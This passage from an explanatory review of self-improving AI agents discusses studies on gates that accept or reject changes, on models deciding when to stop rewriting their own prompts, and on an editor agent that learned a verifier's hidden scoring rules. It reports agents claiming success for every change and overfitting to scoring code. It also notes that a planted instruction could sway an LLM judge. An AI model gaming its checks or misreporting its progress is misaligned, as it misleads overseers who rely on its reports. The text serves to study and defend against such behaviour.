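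The simulator gate's record is perfect by definition, because the gate accepted changes using the same count that defined success. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their registered plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition no gate made any errors. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which is more sensible, and they report both versions. The sizes of the effects depend on the simulator's formula, and three runs per gate are too few to establish how the gates would rank elsewhere.

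The test of self-assessment was also rather weak. The first gate never asked the agent to criticise its change, so the result shows only that an agent told to improve something will report that it has, not that the agent would have missed the problem in a careful review.

A real count would vary by chance, unlike the simulated one, which is the same every time. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each version of a page and about 10 percent sign up. The difference between the two counts has a standard error of about 13. A change that lowers the expected count by six would look like an improvement about a third of the time, so a gate that accepted any rise would let many harmful changes through.

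The six-cycle limit ended these runs, so they don't show when an agent would stop. Park and Choi describe a commercial web service whose agent loop ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop judged its cycles by whether they produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 that it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits were zero or flat. It continued even after recording that nothing was improving, because that observation counted as new analysis. This is one anonymous case without a control, but it fits the concern about step 4, since a loop that accepts every cycle gets no signal to stop.

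### When models decide they are finished

In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), the models decided both whether to keep a change to their instructions and when to stop. Each started with an empty *system prompt*, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation. It could draft a new prompt, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt the draft, reject it or declare that it was finished.

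Stroganov ran each of six models three times under each of three conditions, for 54 runs in all. The "freedom" condition set no goal, "happiness" asked the model to make itself happier, and "improvement" asked it for a better version of itself. In most runs, the model could adopt no more than 20 prompts. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
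|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on the goal. That is true of the table as a whole, but largely because the two Claude models always stopped. Among the other four models, the goal mattered at least as much as the model. They stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when seeking happiness and 1 of 12 when seeking improvement.

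The models that always stopped also rejected most of their own drafts. Opus adopted 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 prompts, and it still didn't stop. At one point the model described "remarkable evolution" when it had mainly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced".

To find out whether adopted prompts were better, Stroganov took a sample from the improvement runs and had each model answer its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if both judgments agreed. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

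| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept revising without making a difference it could detect, and GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse by its own standard. The Claude models' wins came mostly from their first prompt. Six comparisons of their later changes split evenly between better, worse and no difference, which is some evidence that they were right to stop early.

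This is weak evidence because the model under study was always the judge. No outside benchmark measured how good a prompt was, and a model that stopped after one or two changes may have missed a larger improvement. None of the 631 explanations and test notes from the improvement runs mentioned that a result might be due to chance, although the models usually relied on a single conversation per test.

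Each combination was run only three times, so one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points. Technical limits ended Grok-4's improvement runs at 18 or 19 prompts, and each company's hidden default instructions may explain part of the difference between models. Stroganov wrote the paper with Claude's help and discloses this as a possible source of bias. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how newer models behave. The results are still a reason for a team to measure stopping behaviour separately for each model and each goal.

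### When the success criteria change

An agent with an outside test can still learn the test instead of the task, especially if it can read the scoring rules. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated two-armed robot in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to control the robot. Between attempts, a second agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, revised a library of reusable programs and notes for GPT-6 Astra.

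The library for each task went through five rounds of revision on five arrangements of the objects. If a new version succeeded on at least two fewer arrangements than the best one so far, the loop restored the best one. Huang and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on 20 new arrangements. The library's editor saw records of the attempts and whether each had succeeded, and in one of the two conditions it could also read the code that checked for success.

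On 16 of the 25 tasks, that code didn't match the instruction. For example, one instruction was to press some buttons, but the code also required the robot to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses. Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria for these 16 tasks to check only what was in the instruction, then judged the same attempts again.

| Tasks and criteria | Success, code hidden | Success, code visible |
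|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose criteria matched the instruction | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 other tasks, original criteria | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same 16 tasks, rewritten criteria | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the code gave the editor's libraries a lead of about 24 points, which disappeared when the criteria changed. On the button task, the library written with the code visible succeeded on all 20 arrangements under the original criteria and on none under the rewritten ones. When the editor instead read the rewritten criteria for ten tasks, its libraries scored 65.0 percent under those and 13.5 percent under the original ones.

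The new test arrangements didn't reveal the problem, because they used the same criteria as the loop. Hiding the code made the unstated rules harder to discover but didn't remove the problem. Both loops kept or restored libraries according to the original criteria. In a tower-building task, leftover blocks in failed attempts revealed an unstated rule, and both conditions reached 20 successes out of 20.

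Huang and colleagues also combined the libraries from ten tasks and tested them on ten new ones. In 200 attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 65 times with an empty library, 71 times with the library written with the code visible, and 80 times with the library written with the code hidden. The advantage from reading the code therefore didn't carry over to new tasks. The difference of nine successes between the last two conditions could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that hiding the code helps on new tasks.

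In the main comparison, the visible-code libraries' lead shrank by 25.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.7 to 54.4, so the direction of the change is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The researchers also wrote the new criteria themselves, although they checked by hand every attempt whose verdict changed.

### What self-assessment is good for

Letting an agent assess itself can save time and effort. The repair assistant can review a patch in minutes, while the team has to wait a month to learn whether the repair lasts. As Park and Choi point out, an outside evaluator also has to be built for each service, because different services need different measures of success.

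The agent also has records of how it failed, which a score leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, revisions based on those records and a success-or-failure result raised the success rate across all 25 tasks from 24.6 to 47.8 percent. When the assistant fails a job, its log may show that it never opened the right file, which is a much better basis for a change than a lower average score.

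Reading a change can reveal harm that the outside measure misses. Park and Choi's stronger model rejected a change that removed an email check because the change would let in unverified sign-ups. The simulator scored this rejection as a mistake, since sign-ups rose by seven, but the owner of a real service might well agree with the model.

An agent's approval of its own changes may contain no information about whether they helped. In the sign-up experiment, 44 percent of changes helped, and the agent claimed success for all of them, so its claim left the probability that a change had helped at 44 percent. The stronger model's approval raised that probability to only 56 percent. Before deciding how much weight to give its own agent's opinion, a team can make the same calculation using past changes whose results it has confirmed.

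It makes sense to rely on an agent's self-assessment more for finding faults and rejecting drafts than for accepting changes. If the agent wrongly rejects a draft, the team misses an improvement but keeps a version it has already tested, whereas if it wrongly accepts one, the worse version makes the next proposals. Letting the agent end a run by declaring that it is finished takes few resources, and it can work as long as the team also sets a budget for agents that never do so and sometimes restarts a finished run to see whether it stopped too soon.

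### Keeping a test out of the learner's reach

Someone other than the agent has to control the test that decides whether a change is kept. For the repair team, this means storing the reserved jobs, the scoring program and the results where the assistant can't write to them. Park and Choi ran their agent and simulator on separate networks. Before every run, they checked that their control program could fetch a secret string placed beside the simulator and that the agent could not. The simulator could read the agent's finished files, but the agent could not reach the simulator.

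This prevents the agent from changing the score, but the agent can still influence a judge that reads its work. If the judge is a language model, a file can contain an instruction to approve the change. Park and Choi saw no such attempt, but they list it as a remaining risk.

The team should also hide the test jobs and scoring code from the assistant, but state everything it wants in the instructions. If customers need a repair to leave the database format unchanged, the instructions should include that requirement. Otherwise the assistant will be penalised for breaking a rule it had no way to know, as the robot was in the button task.

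Moser and colleagues note that a proposer can gradually learn to predict a hidden gate from its decisions alone, so the team should reveal as little as it can. Withholding detail may reduce performance only slightly. When Park and Choi's simulator gate returned only "accept" or "reject", final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also returned the numbers. With three runs each, that difference could easily be chance.

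How often the team can use the test depends on how easily a useless change passes. Suppose an edit makes the assistant no better or worse, and the old and new versions get different results on 20 of 200 jobs. The new version is equally likely to do better or worse on each of those 20, so a gate that accepts any higher score would pass about 41 percent of such edits.

Requiring at least 15 wins out of 20 lowers the pass rate for useless edits to 2 percent. But an edit that truly wins three quarters of such jobs, a gain of five points overall, would pass only 62 percent of the time. The team can use the loose gate on ordinary development jobs, where mistakes are easy to undo, and save the strict one for a single confirmation on reserved jobs. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which an edit gets one confirmation on reserved tasks and is withdrawn if it fails.

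The confirmation should compare the new version with the last confirmed one, not with the version just before it. A test on 200 jobs would usually miss a one-point drop from a single edit but detect a ten-point drop from ten such edits. The drawback is that if the new version fails, all ten edits are withdrawn, including any good ones.

After a failure, the team restores the last confirmed version and decides what to tell the assistant. Showing it the failed jobs would help it most, but the next confirmation would then need new jobs. If the team reports only the failure, it can still use any further attempts it allowed for when it set the pass mark. The assistant may still be learning despite a failure, since 38 percent of edits worth five points would fail under the strict rule. The team may therefore want to gather more reserved jobs before it gives up on a promising change.
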